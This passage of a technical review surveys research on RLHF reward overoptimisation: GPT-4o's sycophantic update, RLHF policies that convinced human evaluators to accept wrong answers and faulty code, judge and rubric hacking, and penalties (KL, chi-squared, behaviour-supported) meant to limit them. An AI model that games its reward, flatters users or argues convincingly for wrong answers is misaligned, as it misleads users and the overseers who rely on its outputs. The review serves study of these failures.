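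The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable answers.

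The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The small share of users who received the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user signals.

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process.

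GPT‑4o's sycophancy looks more like a flaw in human ratings than a failure of the reward model to predict them. Both the ratings and the A/B tests indicated that users liked the responses, and more ratings of the same kind would probably have reinforced the behaviour. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the new reward signal, so it is unknown how much that signal contributed.

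### Persuasion without correctness

Questions with known answers make human error easier to measure. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained 7-billion-parameter models on two such tasks. In one, the policy read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general Chatbot Arena preferences.

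People then judged whether the outputs were correct. Reading evaluators had three minutes with a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, and programming evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code. RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but it made people more likely to accept the wrong ones.

| | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
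|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained policies produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy, so they were not trying less hard.

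The programming task separates the two errors best. Instead of a learned reward model, it used a simple rule that rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues designed the rule to imitate how people checked code in a pilot study. Its verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. Even with this reward, people accepted nearly half of the faulty programs. Because the rule already predicted human verdicts about as well as another person could, new labels made under the same conditions would not have helped much.

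However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that serious flaws in the set-up inflated the effect. In the reading task, the reward models were not given the story, so they could not check an argument against it. The training code also cut the policy's copy of the story so short that 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. Without that information, the policy could gain reward only by making its answers sound correct.

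Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer language model that could handle it, and had the policy reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had not improved in the original set-up. They then withheld the story from the reward model and truncated the policy's copy again, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

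They did not rerun the programming task or repeat the human study. They did find that the programming task's code cut off about a third of its prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Evaluators in the human study accepted most of the wrong answers they saw on the reading task after RLHF, so there is still evidence that people can be misled this way. It remains uncertain how often RLHF produces such answers when the policy and the reward model have the information they need.

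## How far can a reward model be optimised before quality falls?

Optimising a policy against a reward model usually improves the policy at first, but later the policy mostly exploits the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when people judged summaries from policies optimised to different degrees. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually people liked the policies with higher predicted quality less.

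Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model to measure how quality changed as optimisation increased. In one example, they used a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters to select the highest-scoring of n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
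| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward model scored the right answer highest among ten candidates, but it scored some wrong answers higher when there were more to choose from. As the number of candidates grows, the gold score fluctuates on a single question, though its average over many questions rises smoothly and then falls.

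### The two curves

Gao and colleagues trained each proxy on 90,000 comparisons, kept another 10,000 for testing, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with either best-of-n sampling or PPO. The labels contained no noise, because they always labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They set the starting policy's average gold reward to 0 and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1.

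Their formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. The square root is a natural choice because the best of n draws from a normal distribution grows roughly as √(2 log n), and the KL divergence of best-of-n grows roughly as log n. Simple selection should therefore raise a score about in proportion to d. The fitted laws for the gold reward subtract a growing loss from that gain:

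best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data. Quality improves faster when a is larger, and declines earlier and more steeply when b is larger.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, reaches zero. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2 (4 nats), which takes just under 150 samples per prompt. The reward would not fall back to its starting level until 16 nats, or about 24 million samples per prompt, so a developer who uses best-of-n will rarely see the worst of the decline.

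For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward is a − b − b log d, so the reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak gold reward is about 1.8, at a d of about 4.5 and a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The gold reward returns to zero at about 148 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
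| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.68 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
| 36 | 6 | out of reach | 1.70 |
| 64 | 8 | out of reach | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10 | out of reach | 0.79 |

The coefficients are invented, so these curves illustrate only the general shape. In the real experiments, quality rose and then fell faster per nat of KL divergence with best-of-n than with reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment out to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The law predicted the new results well. The evidence for the reinforcement learning law is weaker, because they chose it after seeing the full runs. It also can't be right near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement. They tried formulas without this flaw, but these either extrapolated worse or needed another constant. They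 also used the law to predict the benefit of several rounds of retraining, assuming that a and b stay the same in each round.

A KL limit of 10 nats allows different amounts of optimisation under best-of-n and PPO. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, whereas under PPO it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some changes to a policy also add divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO started with a larger gap between the two rewards but reached a higher gold reward at its peak. These PPO runs had no KL penalty, and adding one had much the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early.

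### Larger reward models and more data

As the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, b fell smoothly for both methods. For reinforcement learning, the value of a hardly changed. A small fall in b moves the peak a long way, because the peak's position depends exponentially on b. In the example above, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises the best gold reward from 1.8 to 2.2.

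More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance on held-out comparisons. Training for four passes over the same comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, while one pass over four times as many improved it substantially. But when Stiennon and colleagues doubled their training data, the reward model's accuracy rose by only about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for doubling the size of the model.

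A more capable judge also helps when there is an answer key to measure against, as Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found with school-level maths problems. Frozen language models judged each solution without seeing the correct answer, and their verdicts were the only reward. These are the results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters and three judges from the same model family:

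| Judge parameters | Accuracy at start | Accuracy after 150 steps | Answers accepted at start | Answers accepted after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 33% | 9% | 68% | 100% |
| 3 billion | 33% | 25% | 57% | 91% |
| 7 billion | 33% | 33% | 47% | 58% |

This experiment had no safe early phase. None of the 12 combinations of judge and policy produced a detectable gain in accuracy on new problems, although the judges accepted more and more answers. The training method was partly responsible for the lack of improvement, since the 0.5-billion-parameter policy did not detectably improve even when Wang rewarded it for correct answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points from that reward, so the larger policy's failure to improve in the main experiment was due to the judges.

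### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the reward model's errors sooner, as might have been expected. It started out better and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

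Later results are mixed. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini marking each answer against a rubric. Three stronger models from different companies then re-marked the rubric criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. All three rejected about 39% of these new credits at first and about 64% by the end of training. The figures were similar for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

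In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, larger policies did peak sooner when trained to write stories under a judge that reasoned in writing before choosing between two of them. The gold rating of an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and that of a 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, while two smaller policies were still near their best when the measurements ended at about step 460. These peaks are measured in training steps and the earlier ones in nats, so the results don't directly conflict. Under judges that answered immediately, larger policies simply reached higher ratings. Enlarging the judge kept helping even after it was bigger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best of the judges that answered immediately was the largest, at 14 billion parameters.

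Wang asked whether the judge's ability or its lead over the policy matters more. Judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to end up being fooled by a smaller share of wrong answers (a rank correlation of −0.69). The correlation with the judge's lead over the policy was weaker, at −0.30, and could easily have arisen by chance. With only 12 combinations, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations.

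### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats. This follows from their simplified model, in which the gain is at most σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a prompt.

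The KL part uses a general inequality. The average of any quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution, plus the logarithm of the old distribution's average of e^f. Let f be t times the gain in true reward, where t is any positive number. The reference policy in this model chooses without information about the true rewards, so its gain is normally distributed around zero and the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

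gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A policy that moves 2 nats can therefore gain at most 2 standard deviations, however good the information used to train it.

The data part comes from counting the responses that the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM on average are candidates for a new prompt. The data give no information about other responses, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the top covered candidate. The best of N normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log N), and allowing for prompts with no covered candidates replaces N with 1 + 2pM.

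With p = 0.001, the ceilings are:

| Comparisons | KL divergence the data can support (nats) | Maximum gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 2.47 |
| 100,000 | 5.3 | 3.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.6 | 3.90 |
| 10,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.45 |

Each tenfold increase in data supports about 2.3 more nats, but the extra gain shrinks from 0.79 to 0.64 to 0.55 standard deviations. If the policy may move only 3 nats, the ceiling is 2.45 in every row, so more data does not raise it. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can get within a constant factor of the ceiling. Their construction uses all the comparisons on a small set of responses and compares every pair in it. For 100,000 comparisons, the set contains about 450 responses.

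One study tested the effect of data by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and training proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

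The results are therefore strong evidence for logarithmic growth, but they hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M, which explained 99.0%, because the two curves have almost the same shape over this range. When noise changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. Without noise, √(log M) fitted the larger proxies better. The difference matters when planning to collect far more data, because log M implies the same gain from every tenfold increase, while √(log M) implies shrinking gains.

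Aouad and colleagues increased the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so prompt variety grew along with the number of comparisons. They did not train any policies, and tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of the sampled responses that imitates the optimal policy under a KL penalty. The fit is still encouraging, because the theory assumes that gold scores are normally distributed and the ones they inspected were not.

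### Methods without a separate reward model

DPO treats β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as an implicit reward and fits it to preference pairs, so it has no separate reward model to exploit. Offline DPO also doesn't score new responses during training. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality.

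"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" tests DPO and two related methods, SLiC and IPO, on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models were trained on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty. The methods differ in how far they push apart the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. DPO's loss keeps falling as this margin widens, SLiC's stops falling once the margin reaches a set size, and IPO's penalises margins above or below a target. As a stand-in for gold reward, the paper uses how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

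For DPO, IPO and SLiC, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When β was low, so that the policy could move far, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest models began to decline almost immediately. IPO declined least, and its largest model showed little or no decline. DPO and SLiC showed the same rise and fall with a different model and dataset. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single point.

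The reinforcement learning law from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, has the shape of the best-of-n law and fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The data therefore support using the square root but don't show which of the two laws is right.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the training loss, which compares only the two responses in each pair in the dataset and so doesn't determine how much probability the policy gives to other responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain two comparisons between those two, with each preferred once. The loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. That could mean 50% each, or 0.5% each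 with 99% on the third response, which isn't in the data.

In a small simulated task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data. In a related effect, training language models lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses. Some of this seems necessary, since win rates at first improved as the preferred responses became less likely, and fell only after the shift had gone further. The decline in win rates remained after correcting for length, so the models were not just learning to write longer summaries.

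### What a gold model can miss

These curves are only as reliable as the judge used to measure quality. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human feedback with language models, directly compares human and simulated judges. It trains policies on preferences from three sources and evaluates each policy with the same kind of judge that labelled its training data. It also measures variability, meaning how often one label disagrees with the majority of three others.

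| Source of preferences | Variability | Did quality eventually fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, with a quarter of training labels flipped | 0.43 | Yes |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | 0.10 | No |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another (65% against 66%), yet its labels led to the wrong conclusion about overoptimisation. They also made best-of-1,024 look much better than PPO, although PPO had the higher win rate with human judges (55% against 51%). The more varied simulation ranked training methods almost exactly as people did (rank correlation 0.98). *AlpacaFarm* suggests that inconsistent labels may produce a worse reward model, which then breaks down sooner. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues saw a decline even with noise-free labels.

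A gold model can also misjudge responses. In the riddle at the start of this section, it scored the pothole above the sponge. Such errors can shift the apparent peak in either direction. If the gold model shares a weakness with the proxy, the peak appears too late. But optimised responses are unusual text for the gold model too, so it may give low scores to some that people would like, which would make the peak appear too early.

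The story-writing experiments in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* may suffer from the first kind of error. Their gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but nobody compared its judgements of the policies' stories with people's. When one policy reached its highest gold rating, 94% of its stories opened with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot penalise such repetition across prompts. The gold judge also mostly favoured policies trained by judges that answered immediately over those trained by judges that reasoned first. A second, larger judge agreed in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the ranking.

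Using several strong judges reduces dependence on any one, but they can still share a flawed standard. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges using a rubric preferred the trained policy to the original model, even when a strong verifier had provided the training reward. Strong judges without the rubric preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate and less concise.

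### Finding the peak without a gold model

A developer has no gold reward for deciding when to stop training, and the training reward doesn't help. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training reward was highest at or near the final checkpoint, including in the two runs with a weak verifier, where the stronger judges' scores had peaked much earlier.

One proposed signal needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint, the policy generates answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the signal is how much less likely the same policy is to give those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In all four runs, it tracked the stronger judges' scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in those scores.

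The signal could save a developer many expensive judgements, but the evidence comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model. The signal also relies on the rubric, so it can show when the policy stops learning to satisfy the rubric, but not whether satisfying the rubric still improves the answers.

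## Does keeping the policy close to its starting point prevent exploitation?

A developer who can't tell when quality has peaked can still limit how far the policy moves. The KL penalty does this by lowering each response's score based only on how much likelier the response has become since RLHF began, not on whether the reward model scored it correctly.

Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the current policy gives each 1 in 10. With β = 0.1, each loses 0.1 · log(100), or 0.46 points, even if the reward model overrates one of them by 3 points. The penalty therefore helps only to the extent that errors grow with distance from the reference policy. There is some reason to expect this, since the training comparisons usually contain text from similar policies, but distance and error are only loosely related. For example, a policy that opens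 every answer with a greeting that the reference policy used 1% of the time has moved 4.6 nats and may be no worse, while one that puts an invented statistic in half its answers, up from one in twenty, has moved only 0.83 nats.

### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using several strengths of KL penalty. The gold reward levelled off earlier in runs with a penalty, but at any given distance from the reference policy it was the same whatever the penalty. A penalised run therefore ended up roughly where an unpenalised run would have been if stopped sooner.

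At a given distance from the starting policy, penalised runs earned more proxy reward than unpenalised ones, but their gold reward was no higher, so the extra proxy reward was all error. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments.

The researchers also warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's clipping complicates the comparison because it also slows the drift away from the reference policy. Clipping seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

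Early stopping is still much better than no limit. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a language model against a small reward model and treated the score from a larger "gold" model as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81. A developer without a gold model would have to find that penalty some other way. The size of the preference dataset gives some guidance, since the useful KL budget in Aouad and colleagues' model grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Developers can also combine the penalty with other defences, as Coste and colleagues did with a small KL penalty and an ensemble.

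### When a small distance allows a huge score

Limiting the policy's distance from the reference policy works only if policies within that limit cannot gain much from the reward model's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this condition can fail when scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx), with t positive, as x grows. Extreme scores are then rare, but they can still be common enough for a policy near the reference to gain much from them. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

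Suppose a response from the reference policy has a probability of 10^−12 of scoring above one million. A new policy moves a probability of 0.001 onto such responses and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 1,000. The KL divergence is

0.001 · log(0.001 / 10^−12) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats.

Almost any practical KL limit would allow this. If the million-point scores are errors, the policy has gained 1,000 points of proxy reward and no true reward.

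The theorem extends the example to a limit. If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed and have a finite average, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, however small, some policy beats the target within the limit. To see why, move a probability of c/t onto scores above t. This adds at least about c to the average. The KL cost is at most about

(c/t) · log(1 / P(score > t)).

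If the score has a heavy tail, −log P(score > t) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence from the starting policy shrinks to zero as t increases. If the tail is exponential, with P(score > t) = e^(−t), the logarithm term equals t and the KL divergence stays at c.

Extending the result from scores to language models requires that adding a token lead to a predictable next state and that the reward depend only on the finished text. Both assumptions hold for single responses in RLHF. The proof does not assume that the errors are independent of true quality. If true quality is light-tailed, its average cannot change much without a substantial KL divergence from the reference policy. A policy with almost no divergence can then have an enormous proxy reward and be no better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

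The KL penalty works well when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Write the score as V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β).

Because V and X are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V. The policy therefore has the same distribution of true quality as it would if the reward model made no errors, but it moves further from the reference policy. Lowering β keeps raising average true quality, without limit if true quality has no upper bound.

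Whether the reward model's error is independent of true quality matters as much as how heavy the error's tail is. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores unusually good and unusually bad responses exactly, but adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to those within 1 point of the average. Although this noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, nearly all of the very highest scores go to middling responses with large positive errors, so selecting for high scores never raises average quality above 1.

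To find out which case applies, the researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normally distributed. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but its scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model also looked roughly normal. Because random sampling reveals little about extremes, the researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against a baseline of 0.33, but it was so improbable under the starting policy that using it 1% of the time would move the policy 13.4 nats from its starting point while raising the average score by only about 0.02.

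These two models therefore appear to be light-tailed, which suggests that their errors are too, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. If errors were light-tailed and also independent of quality, the theorem would predict steady improvement, but Gao and colleagues saw a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are dependent, because high-error responses contain features that people dislike. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

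The theorem also leaves open whether training would find the disastrous policy. PPO learns from sampled responses, and a run that draws a million responses from the reference policy has about a one-in-a-million chance of including a response whose probability is 10^−12. Capping the reward removes the problem more directly. With a cap of 10 points, the move in the example would add about 0.01 to the average score instead of 1,000. But a cap can do harm where extreme rewards are real, such as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a stock-trading agent that would have no incentive to take very large gains or losses into account.

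### Chi-squared penalties

Another remedy is to charge more for making rare responses common. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − 1, with y drawn from π.

In the million-point example, the policy is 10^9 times as likely as its starting point to produce the extreme responses. The logarithm of that ratio is only 20.7, so the KL divergence is 0.02 nats. The chi-squared divergence is 0.001 · 10^9, or 10^6, so a chi-squared penalty far exceeds the gain of 1,000 unless its weight is very small.

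There is a statistical reason for using the ratio. Suppose the reward model's comparisons come from the reference policy, so that training keeps its errors small on that policy's responses. The average error on a new policy's responses is the reference policy's average of the error multiplied by π/π_ref. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average error under π ≤ √(1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref)) · root-mean-square error under π_ref.

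The penalty limits the first factor, and more data reduces the second. If the million-point scores are the only errors in the example, the root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 1 and the bound is 1,000, which matches the actual average error. No such bound holds for KL divergence, since 0.02 nats was enough to produce the same error.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a chi-squared penalty to DPO. Their version, called χPO, replaces DPO's implicit reward, β · log(π/π_ref), with

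β · (π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)),

and clips the difference between the two responses in each pair. This corresponds to a penalty of β times the KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence.

The combined penalty greatly reduces how much a rare response gains from being overrated. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, overrating a bad type of response by 1.5 points raised its share of the KL-optimal policy's output from 0.001% to 97%. Under the combined penalty, its share rises only about 13-fold, to 0.013%. But the formula does not depend on whether the score is right, so a rare response that deserves its extra 1.5 points also becomes only about 13 times more common.

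Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, the average true reward of a policy trained with χPO falls short of that of any other policy π* by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n). Here n is the number of comparisons in the training data and C = 1 + χ²(π* ‖ π_ref). C is small when the reference policy covers π* well and grows when π* relies on responses that are very rare under π_ref, so matching such a policy takes far more data. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce, even when π* is well covered.

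The guarantee assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy can represent the optimum and that implicit rewards are bounded. It includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of true rewards, so the guarantee is more useful for comparing methods than for calculating how much data to collect. The best β depends on C, which developers don't know. Choosing β without knowing C gives a weaker guarantee, proportional to C/√n.

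In the experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The win rates are averages over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
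| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO tolerated a badly chosen β far better than DPO. The same β is a stronger restraint in χPO, though, and its policies stayed closer to the reference policy. At the best setting for each method, the difference was within the margin of error. χPO also declined after four passes at the higher β, so it reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. The case for it is that developers rarely know the best settings in advance.

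### A bound based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a chi-squared penalty without assuming that the reward was learned from preferences. They call a proxy r-correlated if its scores have a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the starting policy. This standard is more practical than the one in Skalse and colleagues' theorem, which almost no imperfect proxy could meet.

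Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the starting policy. For any policy that produces only behaviour the starting policy could have produced,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy has certainly improved. Best-of-n sampling shows how conservative the bound is. Its chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) when no response is likely to appear twice. The table assumes a correlation of 0.7 and normally distributed scores. Its last column shows the true gain if the errors are also normal and independent of true quality.

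| n | Proxy gain | Lower bound on true gain | True gain with independent normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 1.77 | −0.23 | 1.24 |

The bound stops guaranteeing any improvement at n = 12, or about 1.6 nats. It allows for the worst errors consistent with the correlation, and real errors may be much less harmful. Using the bound also requires an estimate of r, and therefore some measurements of the true reward.

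The evidence that chi-squared beats KL in RLHF is weak. With the best weight for each penalty, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL. The 0.13 gap is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The chi-squared runs varied less, but using either penalty mattered far more than the choice between them. Laidlaw and colleagues did not report a policy trained directly on the larger reward model, because they found that enough optimisation could exploit that model too.

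A different part of Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal made more difference outside RLHF. The usual penalty compares the actions two policies would take in the same situation, while theirs compares how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. In a simulated diabetes task, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the actions but eventually takes patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

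| Diabetes task | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 |
| Training on the true reward | −43.4 |

For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent. They may differ for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations. The broader comparison takes more computation because it can't be calculated directly. Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second network alongside the policy to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the starting policy's, and used its output to estimate the divergence.

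### Anchoring to the reward model's data

All these penalties measure distance from the policy's starting point, the reference policy, but a reward model's accuracy depends on its own training data. If that data includes responses from several models, the reward model may be reliable on text that the reference policy rarely produces, yet the penalties would still discourage that text.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) anchors the policy to the preference data. The reward model keeps its original token-predicting layer alongside the new scoring layer, and learns both to score responses and to predict the next token in the preference dataset. During RLHF, a token counts as supported if the token-predicting layer gives it a probability above zero. A neural network's probabilities are never exactly zero, so any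 implementation needs a cut-off above zero.

The method then changes PPO's value function, the network that predicts future reward. It gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value, no matter how highly the reward model scores the finished response. Once the policy uses only supported tokens, their values are the same as in ordinary training. The policy can therefore move far from its starting point without penalty, as long as it stays within the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

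Dai and colleagues tested whether support predicts accuracy by comparing the proxy's preferences with those of a gold model on responses from RLHF runs. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs of supported responses, about the same as on its test set. On unsupported responses, agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above chance. Unsupported tokens also became much more common in ordinary runs as overoptimisation set in.

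In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained against three proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter gold model scored the results. With the new method, the gold reward kept rising throughout training for all three proxies and finished above every alternative tested, including a KL penalty and two kinds of ensemble. In runs with a KL penalty, the gold reward began to fall at distances from the starting policy that the new method passed without a decline. This is good evidence that the reference policy is not the best anchor, at least when a gold model is used in place of human judgement.

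In theory, the method steadily improves the policy until it reaches what the reward model scores as the best policy using only supported tokens. But this proxy still disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of supported pairs. Padding, bullet points and flattery all consist of ordinary words that are common in preference data, so restricting the policy to supported tokens may do little to prevent them. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a well-trained reward model, and that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported responses.

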